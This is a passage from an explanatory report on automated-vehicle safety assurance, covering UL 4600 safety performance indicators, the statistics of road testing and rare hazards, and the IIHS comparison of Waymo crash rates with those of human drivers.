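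The safest response here was to remain still, although pulling over would have been sensible in many other situations because a car is normally safer at the roadside than in a traffic lane. A developer therefore has to specify when a vehicle must stop and when it may move again. Two Waymo recalls concern the decision to move again. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), a recall in November 2026 covered robotaxis that failed to stay stopped when police directed them by hand.

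By July 2026, driverless vehicles' interference with emergency crews had become a national issue in the United States. NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of such incidents in a letter to developers. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency told developers to focus on the problem immediately and said it would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

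The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (2026) cites a TechCrunch investigation that found at least six cases, up to March, in which emergency personnel had to take control of Waymo vehicles. In one case, the officer who took control was responding to a mass shooting.

In its letter, NHTSA called the inability to detect and respond to emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency", ISO 21448's term for a shortcoming in a vehicle that is working as designed. The agency also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", so a developer can hardly treat them as unforeseeable departures from the domain. NHTSA set no performance standard, such as a maximum time for clearing a fire engine's path, and specified no penalties, but it warned that it would continue to use its enforcement powers.

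Koopman and Widen think it is impractical for a vehicle developer to analyse every way a stopped car could disrupt a city, so they suggest constraints on behaviour instead. For example, a robotaxi might have to leave the travel lanes whenever a fire truck with its lights and siren on is nearby, even if its software estimates no risk of collision. It might also have to avoid a street where another robotaxi is already stuck. The second rule would help limit mass strandings without requiring the software to identify why the first car had stopped.

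### Should safety depend on a "given environment"?

Koopman and Widen use these incidents to argue for changing the definition of safety. They object to the phrase "given environment" in UL 4600's definition of a safety case, because the environment of a public road changes and nobody can fully describe it. They worry most that a developer could show that a vehicle is safe within its ODD and treat whatever happens outside it as someone else's responsibility. In their view, a driverless vehicle must be acceptably safe in whatever conditions it meets, even if all it can do is end the trip.

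Their proposed definitions replace the given environment with a set of constraints:

- A loss is any adverse outcome, including harm to society as well as injury and damage.
- Risk combines the probability of a loss, or a pattern of losses, with how much the consequences matter to the people affected.
- A safety constraint is a limit on risk, or on some other aspect of the system, that stakeholders require.
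- A system is acceptable if its safety case shows that it meets all its safety constraints.
- A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that safety engineering has ensured that the system meets a comprehensive set of these constraints.
- Safety engineering continues throughout the system's life and includes feedback from the field.

The new definitions cover more than ODD departures. Suppose automated vehicles cut annual road deaths in a city from 100 to 50, but pedestrian deaths rise from 15 to 30. Total risk has halved, yet the vehicles would violate a constraint against increasing the danger to pedestrians. Blocking a fire engine would also count as a loss, even if the robotaxi never touched anything.

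Koopman and Widen considered keeping the old wording and interpreting it more broadly, but rejected this because companies that want to comply cheaply have an incentive to choose the narrowest reading. The concern is plausible, since UL 4600 already leaves the acceptable level of risk to be defined in the safety case.

A boundary is still useful because it lets testers judge how much of the claimed range they have covered. Every test takes place in particular conditions, and a crash rate applies only to a range of them. If a developer claims that a taxi is safe in rain up to 2.5 mm an hour, testers can try it at 1, 2 and 2.5 mm, and then at 3 mm to see whether it responds to leaving its domain. If the developer instead claims that the taxi is acceptably safe in any environment, a single bad crash might refute the claim, but testers cannot tell how much of the range they have covered. A vehicle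 also needs defined limits in order to refuse trips outside them.

Koopman and Widen would keep the ODD but remove its boundary from the definition of a safety case, so that a developer cannot use it to limit what the case must cover. They still expect vehicles to respond when they exceed their operational limits, and they would let a safety case assign enforcement of the ODD to human operators where appropriate.

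Hawkins and colleagues achieve much of this while keeping the traditional definition. Their top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Two claims support it, one for operation inside the defined context and another for operation outside it. For the second, the developer has to show that the vehicle detects when it is leaving that context, has a strategy for remaining sufficiently safe outside it, and crosses the boundary safely in both directions.

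This arrangement seems better because it gives testers a definite boundary and still makes the developer responsible for what happens beyond it. UL 4600's snow example follows the same logic, but the standard's definition of a safety case does not make that obvious, so Koopman and Widen's complaint about the wording is still partly justified.

The claim about operation outside the boundary will usually be the weaker of the two. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that developers can analyse only the outside conditions they can imagine. Before release, testers can spray a taxi with heavier artificial rain than its ODD allows and time its response, but they will test it with a worker in yellow only if someone has thought of yellow clothing. Hawkins and colleagues' guidance also covers only work done before deployment. Koopman and Widen insist on feedback from the field, which fills part of that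 gap.

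## What makes a measurement a safety performance indicator

Feedback from the field is most useful when the developer has decided beforehand which results would show that the safety case is wrong. UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators (SPIs) for this. The first edition described them as performance metrics specifically related to safety, which is broad enough to include many doubtful measurements. For example, a company might include how smoothly its vehicle takes corners, although rough cornering may be unrelated to crashes.

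Koopman's *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an SPI more strictly, as "a metric supported by evidence" that uses a comparison with a threshold "to condition a claim in a safety case". *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) quotes the same wording from the 2023 edition of the standard.

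### The definition, part by part

A metric is a value, such as incidents per million kilometres or mistakes per thousand repairs. It can describe the vehicle, the engineering process, or how well staff follow procedures.

"Supported by evidence" means the value comes from measurement. If an engineer calculates from a data sheet that a camera should miss 1% of pedestrians, that figure can be part of the argument, but it can't be an SPI, because it will stay at 1% whatever happens on the road.

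Comparing the value with the threshold gives a result of true or false. The threshold may be a single number or something more complicated, such as a set of safe combinations of vehicle speed and distance. A false result is an SPI violation.

Finally, each SPI conditions a particular claim, which means that the result determines whether the claim holds. Under UL 4600, anything related to safety belongs in the safety case. So if a company's metric seems important for safety but doesn't test any claim in the safety case, either the metric has little to do with safety or the safety case is missing a claim.

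*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) adds that an indicator needs a stated exposure, the amount of operation over which to make the comparison. In their aviation example, at most one aircraft may run off the side of the runway in a million trips on the ground. Without the number of trips, there is no way to tell whether a count of one is good or bad.

### From a camera figure to an SPI

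Koopman gives "1% false negatives on camera #1", where a false negative is an object the camera misses, as an example of a metric that is not a safety performance indicator. The figure may be accurate, but it has no threshold and no claim, so nobody can tell whether 1% is good enough.

It is also unclear whether the 1% refers to video frames or pedestrians. Tracking software can fill in where a pedestrian was if the camera misses one frame in a hundred at random, but not if the camera misses one pedestrian in a hundred altogether, because then there is nothing to track.

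To turn the figure into an SPI, the developer has to start from the claim. Suppose the safety case claims that the vehicle overlooks no more than 1 pedestrian in 100,000. It has a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and it overlooks a pedestrian only if all three miss. The developer allows the camera to miss 2% of pedestrians, the lidar 1% and the radar 5%. If the sensors fail independently, the combined rate is

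0.02 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. These figures are invented, but they supply what the original metric lacked. The SPI is now that camera 1 missed no more than 2% of the last 100,000 pedestrians within 50 metres, and it conditions the sub-claim that the camera is good enough for its share of the work.

A measured miss rate of 1% satisfies this SPI. But on a vehicle whose lidar misses 4% of pedestrians, the camera would be allowed to miss at most 0.5%, so a rate of 1% would violate the SPI.

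The developer also has to limit false positives, where a sensor reports an object that isn't there. A camera that reported pedestrians everywhere would never miss one, but the vehicle would keep braking unnecessarily. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the voting version of UL 4600 requires both false negative and false positive rates to support the claim that the vehicle perceives its surroundings acceptably well.

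Counting missed detections is hard because a vehicle has no record of objects it never detected. Koopman's blog post *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020) suggests comparing redundant sensors. If the lidar and radar both report a pedestrian and the camera does not, the vehicle can accept the majority result and log a probable camera miss. But if two sensors miss the same pedestrian, the vehicle would log the third sensor's correct detection as a false alarm.

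This weakness matters because the calculation assumed that the sensors fail independently. If half of the lidar's misses are people whom the camera also misses, the two sensors both miss the same 50 pedestrians in 10,000, instead of the 2 expected if they failed independently. With the radar included, the vehicle overlooks 25 pedestrians in 100,000, which is 25 times the claimed rate, even though each sensor is within its own limit. The developer therefore needs a separate SPI for how often sensors fail together.

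### Performance indicators, monitors and aviation

Companies also track key performance indicators (KPIs), such as fuel economy, to manage a project or improve a product. The same quantity can be used for both a KPI and an SPI. A taxi's average distance from cyclists is a KPI, since more room is generally better and the average can improve gradually. An SPI needs a limit, which in one of Koopman's examples is 1 metre for a certain speed and type of street. A pass at 0.9 metres breaks that limit, even though it is only 10% closer, and someone has to correct the vehicle's behaviour. A fleet that averages 1.6 metres could still break the limit many times, with passes at 0.8 metres.

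Unlike an SPI, an on-board safety monitor watches one vehicle during a trip so that the vehicle can respond at once, for instance by pulling over when visibility drops below 150 metres. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) gives the example of the robotaxi company Zoox, whose "robot monitor" keeps an overall assessment of the vehicle's hardware and software.

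An SPI violation may require no immediate action by any vehicle. If a claim allows one incident of some type per 100 million km and a vehicle has one, the operator needs the whole fleet's records to determine whether it was the one allowed or part of a trend.

Monitors can still supply data for SPIs. Each time a taxi pulls over in fog, its monitor has worked as intended. The operator has to count these stops separately to test the claim that thick fog is rare. As *CUBICS* (2026) points out, run-time monitors typically report whether the vehicle has broken a constraint, not how likely a failure is.

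Aviation used the term SPI before UL 4600 did. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, defines an SPI as a "data-based parameter used for monitoring and assessing safety performance" (quoted in Beatty, 2018, *Indicating Safety Performance*). The definition includes neither a threshold nor a claim. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* links indicators to an organisation's objectives and treats their targets separately. For example, a country might aim, within three years, to halve the number of aircraft that run off the runway, and use the number per million departures as its indicator. If it misses the target, it has improved too slowly, but this doesn't necessarily mean that an argument about the aircraft has failed.

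Koopman regards the aviation use as narrower because it concerns operations and safety management, whereas an SPI under UL 4600 can also measure technical performance and the design process. The aviation use is looser in that ICAO accepts qualitative indicators, such as an assessment of an airline's safety culture. Beatty reports that some people in the industry use "SPI" for a general area of risk.

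### What a violation proves

If an SPI fits its claim, a violation shows that the claim is false, but the absence of violations does not show that the claim is true, because an SPI catches only some of the ways a claim can fail. Ratiu and colleagues make this point about individual SPIs and add that a safety case is usually too large for a developer to attach an SPI to every claim.

For example, a developer might claim that its taxis rarely pass within 1 metre of a pedestrian, and count close passes using the taxis' own sensors. If a taxi passes half a metre from a pedestrian because it failed to detect them, it won't log the close pass, so the count will miss evidence against the claim.

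How much support a clean record gives depends on how likely the SPI was to reveal a problem. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that a claim is false. If it is false, the SPI has a 60% chance of showing a violation within a year, and if it is true there will be no violation. After a year without one, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the claim is false:

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 4%

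If the SPI had a 5% chance of revealing the problem, the same clean year would lower the probability only from 10% to about 9.5%.

This calculation goes beyond what UL 4600 requires. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) criticises the true-or-false result because sustained good performance is credited only indirectly, through periodic reviews. Probabilities would let the developer's confidence rise as well as fall. They are less crude than a threshold but harder to check, and someone would have to estimate figures like the 60%, which are often little better than guesses.

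One event is seldom enough to refute a claim about a rate, because a few unlucky events can push the measured rate over its limit even when the claim is true.

A violation also does not mean a crash is imminent. Koopman describes a vehicle with two computers, either of which can keep it running. The safety case assumes that each fails about once a year, but one fails every ten minutes. The vehicle could drive all day without anyone noticing the failures, because the other computer takes over each time.

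The vehicle is in danger when both computers are down at once. If a failed computer takes a minute to restart and the two fail independently, the assumed failure rates imply a double failure about once in 260,000 years of continuous driving, while the actual rates imply one about every five years. Tracking the SPI on computer failures would expose this discrepancy on the first day, while the vehicle was still driving normally.

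### Leading and lagging indicators

A lagging indicator counts losses and incidents that have already occurred, such as injuries. A leading indicator, such as the computer failures, gives warning before losses occur. Near misses are harder to classify. Koopman treats them as partly leading, because a fleet with many of them will probably crash eventually. ICAO groups such events with the lagging indicators and uses "leading" for measures of what an organisation does to stay safe, such as how often an airport scares birds away.

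According to Ratiu and colleagues, a note in chapter 16 of UL 4600 states that relying only on lagging indicators is unacceptable. Every crash that such an indicator counts is harm that the safety case was supposed to prevent. Crashes are also rare, so a small fleet may go a year without one even if it is unsafe. ICAO warns that such a record can give false confidence to an organisation close to an accident. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, written for the planned British regulator of automated vehicles, concludes that a single measure based on traffic safety statistics is not sufficient.

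Even a large fleet with a good record may be getting less safe. Operators can gradually relax safeguards to improve the service, while nothing goes wrong and nobody notices the risk rising. Denney and Pai call this "practical drift".

Denney and Pai illustrate this with an aircraft that steers itself along the ground, using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. One safeguard is meant to disconnect the network when the aircraft strays too far off course. The safeguard fails in 8 of 32 tests before deployment, so they estimate that it works 75% of the time. They set an SPI of no more than 2 failures in 10 trips.

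The operators then let the aircraft stray further before the network disconnects, so that more aircraft can use the runway. By the original standard, the safeguard now fails on 4 trips out of 10. The estimated probability of running off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. After the operators also delay the emergency braking, it reaches 24 in 100,000, though there could still have been no accidents.

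The example also shows how easily a threshold can be too strict. A safeguard that failed at the same 25% rate as in the tests would have more than 2 failures in 10 trips almost half the time.

A weakness of leading indicators is that someone has to show they predict losses. Koopman notes that researchers know the ratio of minor to severe crashes for human drivers, but driverless cars may have a different one. Companies may also be tempted to choose indicators that are easy to measure. UL 4600 highly recommends comparing the predictions of leading metrics with later lagging results and recalibrating the metrics. If a developer expects one crash for every 1,000 near misses and the fleet has five per 1,000, the limit on near misses is probably too high.

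A developer deciding whether to release a vehicle has little choice but to use leading indicators, because the vehicle has not yet carried passengers without a safety driver.

### Six indicators for a taxi service

The table applies the definition to the invented city taxi service. Most of the types come from Koopman's examples, but the thresholds are invented. A real developer would have to derive them from the safety case.

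| Indicator | Claim | Metric | Threshold | What a violation would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | The taxis injure people no more than once per 5 million km | Injury crashes across the fleet | 1 per 5 million km | The service is more dangerous than the safety case allows, for reasons still to be found |
| Following distance | The taxi almost always leaves room to stop if the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² | Share of time behind other vehicles with too small a gap | 0.1% | The taxi follows too closely, or other drivers cut in more often than the developer assumed |
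| Pedestrian buffer | The taxi rarely passes within 1 m of a pedestrian | Passes closer than 1 m | 1 in 10,000 passes | The taxi plans its path badly or mispredicts where people will walk |
| Correlated sensor failures | The camera and lidar miss pedestrians independently | Pedestrians whom both miss, according to radar or later review | 3 in 10,000 pedestrians | The taxi overlooks more people than the developer calculated |
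| Maintenance errors | Technicians leave the sensors correctly aligned | Misaligned sensors that inspectors find after repairs | 2 per 1,000 repairs | Taxis in service may see less well than the ones the developer tested |
| Unforecast snow, which the ODD assumes to be rare | Such snow falls on no more than 1 trip in 10,000 | Trips with unforecast snow, from taxi logs and weather stations | 1 in 10,000 trips | Stops in traffic lanes add more risk than the developer argued |

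Only the crash indicator is lagging. It tests the broadest claim, but a violation gives the developer little idea of what to fix. A maintenance violation points to a particular workshop procedure, and inspectors can find the violation before the taxi goes back on the road.

The following-distance indicator can show a violation even when the taxis drive well, because another car can cut in and shorten the gap. The claim is still false, so the developer has to make the taxis restore the gap faster or argue that the shorter gaps are acceptable.

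The snow indicator tests only the assumption about the weather, and it must be measured over at least a year, because a week of data from July would pass whether or not the assumption was true. Koopman recommends similar measurements for any hazard that a developer treats as very rare.

### What chapter 16 and the other chapters require

Chapter 16 of UL 4600 requires the developer to build SPIs into the safety case, and then sets requirements for defining them. Koopman sorts the SPIs in the standard into several kinds:

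- how the whole vehicle behaves, including collisions and breaches of traffic rules
- whether hazards, component failures and detection errors are more frequent than the safety case assumes
- how often surprises occur, such as an object that the vehicle keeps switching between two categories
- how often the vehicle needs its fallback responses, and how often they work

The last kind matters because a small drop in a success rate can mean a large increase in failures. If the safety case assumes that a fallback works 99% of the time but it works only 90% of the time, recoveries fail ten times as often as expected.

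The chapter also requires the developer to collect SPI violations and the underlying data, and to use them to improve the item, which can mean changing the vehicle, its operation or the safety case. A further clause covers data that are not SPIs. For example, if an operator records hard braking without a threshold and later finds that it becomes more common in the weeks before crashes, the developer can make hard braking an SPI by setting a limit and connecting it to a claim.

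That clause helps with gaps in the original set. Ratiu and colleagues also try to detect these gaps, using what they call meta-SPIs. One meta-SPI looks for losses that occur when no SPI lower in the argument has shown a violation. If a taxi hits a pedestrian while every sensor, planning and maintenance indicator is within its limit, the set gave no warning and needs additions. This check works only after a loss, but another compares levels within the safety case. It can reveal a gap, for example, when close passes exceed their limit but none of the indicators beneath them do.

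Chapter 5 also requires SPIs where evidence concerns aspects of the item that are difficult to reproduce, and highly recommends metrics for the company's safety culture. Chapter 9 requires the developer to record which configuration of the item produced each piece of SPI data. Without that record, the fleet average could obscure a poor software version. For example, if 90 taxis run a version with 1 close pass per 10,000, 10 taxis run a version with 6, and all the taxis drive equally far, the fleet average is 1.5.

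Under Chapter 14, a developer analysing how a software update affects safety must consider whether the SPIs need updating too. New perception software might report low confidence less often because it recognises more objects, or because it gives higher confidence scores. In the second case, an SPI that counts low-confidence detections would improve even though the taxi recognised objects no better, and the developer would have to set a new threshold for it.

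## How much driving it takes to test a claim

Many SPI thresholds are rates, such as one incident per 100 million km. A few unlucky events can push a measured rate over its limit, so an operator needs to know how often chance alone would produce a given count.

### What one, two or three incidents prove

Suppose the safety case allows one incident of some kind per 100 million km, and the fleet has driven 50 million km. If the vehicles exactly meet this budget, the expected number of incidents is 0.5. When incidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count. For an expected number μ, the probability of exactly *k* incidents is

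P(*k*) = e^(−μ) × μ^*k* / *k*!

With μ = 0.5, the probability of no incident is e^(−0.5), or 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of at least one. The table compares this fleet with one whose true rate is five times the budget (μ = 2.5).

| Incidents in 50 million km | Probability if the fleet is on budget | Probability at five times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 39% | 92% |
| At least 2 | 9% | 71% |
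| At least 3 | 1.4% | 46% |

An operator who treated the first incident as proof that the claim was false would reject a true claim 39% of the time. Exactly one incident is slightly more likely when the incident rate is on budget (30%) than when it is five times the budget (21%). Exactly three incidents are about 17 times as likely at the higher rate, so observing three comes close to refuting the claim.

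This is not quite proof that the claim is false, because 1.4% is the probability of such a record if the claim is true, not the probability that the claim is true. Such a record is also more likely to appear by chance in a large safety case. If an operator tracks 100 independent claims like this one and every rate is exactly on budget, there is a 77% chance that at least one will show three or more incidents.

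Waiting for a third incident is also risky, because a fleet at five times the budget would reach three less than half the time. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) argues that developers must respond to every incident, including near misses, and not wait for fatal crashes to form a trend. One incident can also refute a claim that something never happens. If the safety case says that a taxi never drives with its lidar disconnected, a single crash with the lidar disconnected disproves it.

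The Poisson calculation fails when incidents come in clusters. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) mentions a defective software update that causes several severe crashes before the company can withdraw it. If incidents always came in threes, a fleet on budget would average one cluster per 300 million km and have a 15% chance of a cluster within 50 million km. Three incidents in that distance would then be fairly weak evidence against the claim.

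### How far to drive without an incident

At a rate λ, the probability of no incident over a distance *d* is e^(−λ*d*). For a clean record to support the claim with confidence *C*, a fleet at the budgeted rate should have only a 1 − *C* chance of producing one:

e^(−λ*d*) = 1 − *C*

*d* = −ln(1 − *C*) / λ

For 95% confidence, the fleet has to drive about 300 million km, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. The distance rises to about 474 million km if one incident happens and about 630 million km if two do.

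A clean record over 100 million km does not confirm that a fleet meets a budget of one accident per 100 million km, because a fleet exactly on budget would have such a record 37% of the time. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proves more generally that 1/*p* samples cannot reliably distinguish a system that has an accident with probability *p* from one that never has an accident.

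Suppose the hypothetical city taxi service makes 10,000 trips a day of 5 km each. It would take more than 16 years to drive 300 million km. Testing its claim of no more than one injury per 5 million km would take 15 million km, or 300 days. The claims about the worst outcomes therefore take longest to test.

A vehicle whose true incident rate is half the budget can also fail the test, because it still has a 78% chance of at least one incident in 300 million km. Koopman and Wagner think proving safety by road testing alone would probably take billions of miles, which is infeasible before release.

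*Certified Control* (2021) quotes a requirement of 275 million miles (443 million km) to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars kill less often than human drivers, who cause about one death per 100 million miles. At the time, Waymo claimed 20 million miles. By June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver. That is nearly the required distance, but 275 million miles is enough only if there are no deaths and the vehicle doesn't change. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes.

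### When the software or the conditions change

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) points out that a constant-rate calculation suits an unchanging vehicle in statistically unchanging conditions. But robotaxis receive software updates and move into new areas. *Certified Control* takes the strict view that any change to the code invalidates the earlier statistics. On that view, a taxi service that updates its software every 30 days never collects more than 1.5 million km of evidence about one version. A month without an incident would show only that the incident rate is below one per 500,000 km, a limit 200 times the budget.

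Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because dividing them would weaken the statistics, and it relies on a separate safety review before each release. Pooling makes sense for measuring the harm the service has done so far, but it provides less evidence about the newest version. Suppose a fleet drives 290 million km without an incident and then installs an update that raises the incident rate to ten times the budget. The fleet still has a 37% chance of driving another 10 million km without an incident. The operator would then appear to have 95% confidence in a claim that the update had made false.

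*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) proposes a way to give the old driving record partial weight after a major update or a move to another country. It treats the failure rates before and after the change as two unknown but related quantities. The more similar the two rates are likely to be, the more the old record counts. The developer has to justify its estimate of that similarity, perhaps by running both versions on the same recorded situations.

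Even with the same software, the overall rate can change because the mix of conditions changes. Suppose a vehicle has 0.5 incidents per 100 million km on dry roads and 8 on wet roads. In a city where 5% of the driving is on wet roads, the overall rate is

0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 8 ≈ 0.9

which is within the budget of 1. In a city where the share is 20%, the rate is 2.0, or twice the budget. Wet roads may be inside the ODD in both cities, so checking the ODD would not reveal the problem.

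*Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, 2026) therefore recommends estimating how common each type of condition is and a separate accident rate for each. In one of its illustrations, five vehicles drive 500 miles in total without an accident. Two types of condition each turn out to make up about a quarter of the driving, rather than the tenth the assessor expected, and one of them has the highest estimated accident rate. With Popov's figures, this raises the predicted overall accident rate by about 7%, whereas an assessor who tracked only accidents per mile would have become more confident in the vehicles' safety.

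### Faster answers from leading indicators

Near misses are more common than crashes, so counting them tests a claim sooner. If there is one incident for every 1,000 near misses, the budget of one incident per 100 million km corresponds to one near miss per 100,000 km, and the taxi service should expect 15 a month. If the true rate doubles, it will have about 30, a count that would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 months at the budgeted rate. Over the same month, the expected number of incidents rises from 0.015 to 0.03, a change too small to notice.

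The operator can therefore detect a change in near misses within weeks, but what that change means for safety depends on the assumed ratio of incidents to near misses. Confirming the ratio on the road takes as long as testing the original claim. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 1 near miss in 1,000 leads to an incident, the operator needs about 3,000 near misses with no incidents. At one near miss per 100,000 km, that takes 300 million km of driving. To save time, the developer has to get the ratio from another source, such as simulations of how each near miss could have ended.

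The ratio also has to stay the same. An update that makes taxis brake later might leave the number of near misses unchanged but make each one more dangerous.

A developer can also break the rate of harm into parts that are easier to measure. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) combines the rate at which obstacles appear with the probability that the perception system fails to detect one. If an obstacle appears every 10,000 km and the system misses 1 in 10,000, it will miss one every 100 million km. The developer can measure the first figure with a modest amount of driving. To support the second with 97.5% confidence, the system would have to detect about 37,000 obstacles without a miss. Having 97.5% confidence in each figure gives at least 95% confidence in both together.

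This saves time because the developer can record or stage obstacles much faster than a taxi would meet them. But the obstacles have to be independent examples that resemble those on the road, so 37,000 video frames of the same cardboard box would not be enough. The calculation also leaves out crashes in which the vehicle detects the obstacle but responds badly.

### Very many hazards, each of them rare

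A total rate of surprises does not show how many kinds of hazard produce it. Imagine two fleets that each have one surprise per million km, where a surprise is an event the vehicle handles badly and the developer did not foresee. In the first fleet, the surprises come from 10 kinds of hazard, each occurring once per 10 million km. In the second, they come from 10,000 kinds, each occurring once per 10 billion km.

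After 50 million km, both fleets have had about 50 surprises. The first has probably met all 10 kinds, and fixing every kind it has met should leave less than 1% of the original risk. The second has met about 50 of its 10,000 kinds. Fixing those would remove only 0.5% of the risk, and the fleet would have to drive almost 7 billion km to meet half of the kinds.

The second fleet's hazards are heavy-tailed. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that such hazards could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety only by driving and fixing failures as they occur. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares this approach to studying a lottery by buying a million tickets, which would probably not include the grand prize, the outcome that matters most.

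Many of the rare kinds are combinations of ordinary things. In one of Koopman's examples, a person rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, and the car should stop and then proceed once the way is clear. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A car could be trained on thousands of examples of people, poles and stop signs without learning this difference.

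Simulation only partly solves the problem. Koopman and Wagner imagine a developer who drives 10 million test miles, records 100 million miles of road data and uses the recordings to simulate 10 billion miles. A type of event that occurs on average once every 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being missing from the recordings. Unless an engineer thinks to add it, it will also be missing from the simulation, however many miles the simulation covers.

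A developer can estimate how much of the tail is still unseen from the surprises so far. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once:

Chance that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once / total number of surprises

If a fleet has had 1,000 surprises and 120 of them were the only one of their kind, the estimated chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is 120/1,000, or 12%. This assumes that each of the 1,000 surprises was equally likely to arrive last. Only those 120 would have been new to the developer if they had arrived last, because each of the others shares its kind with at least one other surprise.

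The estimate differs between the two imaginary fleets even though both have had 50 surprises. In the first, where most kinds have appeared several times, the estimate is typically below 1%. In the second, nearly every kind has appeared only once, so it is close to 100%.

The developer can also turn the estimate into a rate. If the 1,000 surprises happened over 50 million km, the fleet averages one surprise per 50,000 km and should meet a new kind about once every 417,000 km. This rate does not measure how dangerous the new kind will be. A developer who needs a limit on harm has to add an assumption about severity, for example that unseen kinds are no worse on average than those already seen.

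The result also depends on what counts as a kind. An analyst who separates workers in yellow from workers in orange will find more kinds that appear only once than an analyst who groups them together. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests counting a failure as new if the existing fixes would not have prevented it. If a fix for workers in yellow also works for workers in orange, the two count as one kind.

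Li and colleagues also address repeated checking. A developer who recalculates the estimate after every test and stops as soon as it looks low enough may have stopped at a lucky moment. Their method produces an upper limit that holds, with a chosen probability, at every check. They show that nobody can set a useful limit before seeing the data, because the hazards might have such a heavy tail that almost everything remains unseen. The basic version of their method also assumes that the tests are independent samples of the conditions in which people will use the system, so a developer whose fleet has driven only in summer could not use it to estimate surprises in winter.

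*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing idea to conditions that appear in the data too rarely to give a reliable result. This is useful because a perception system that has encountered one overturned lorry may be little better prepared for the next than a system that has encountered none.

### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

The best-known safety claim about robotaxis is that they crash less often than human drivers. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, published a test of this claim, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 that companies must send to the US road safety agency.

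Companies had to report even trivial contacts, while human drivers often don't report real crashes to the police. To make the two comparable, the three researchers first reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents. They then removed incidents that were not crashes, were not on public roads or did not involve the automated system, along with two with incomplete descriptions. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on it. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the cases where no two did. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, or 22%.

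The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company published its mileage. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles (80 million km), or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. It was 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, but the Austin figure is based on only two Waymo crashes.

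Teoh and colleagues say the subjective coding may be their study's main limitation. Their data allow a rough check of how much it matters. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes instead of 64. The researchers judged 308 other Waymo incidents in driverless operation too minor to report. They would have had to misjudge 139 of these, or 45%, to eliminate the difference, which seems unlikely.

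Other limitations are harder to quantify:

- Waymo drove in only part of each urban area. The human figures for San Francisco also cover Oakland and other places nearby.
- Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. No mileage figures by speed limit were available to adjust for this.
- About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which helps to explain why its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.
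- The results apply to Waymo in the places and years studied, and not to other companies or future locations.

The Waymo data included no fatal crashes, but at the human rate only about 1.1 would be expected over that distance. Human drivers would have had none about a third of the time, so the absence of fatal crashes is only weak evidence that Waymo's rate is lower.

Waymo's newer figures, updated on 24 September 2026, cover more than five times the distance and run up to June (Waymo, 2026). Over 271.3 million miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the company estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. This is Waymo's own analysis, but it publishes the data so that others can repeat the work. Like the IIHS study, the analysis excludes freeways, where construction zones later led to recalls.

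### What a lower average can hide

Koopman and Widen accept that automated vehicles should cause no more harm overall than human drivers, but they do not think this is enough. In one of their hypothetical cases, road deaths fall by half, but everyone harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. They call such a shift in who is harmed "risk transfer".

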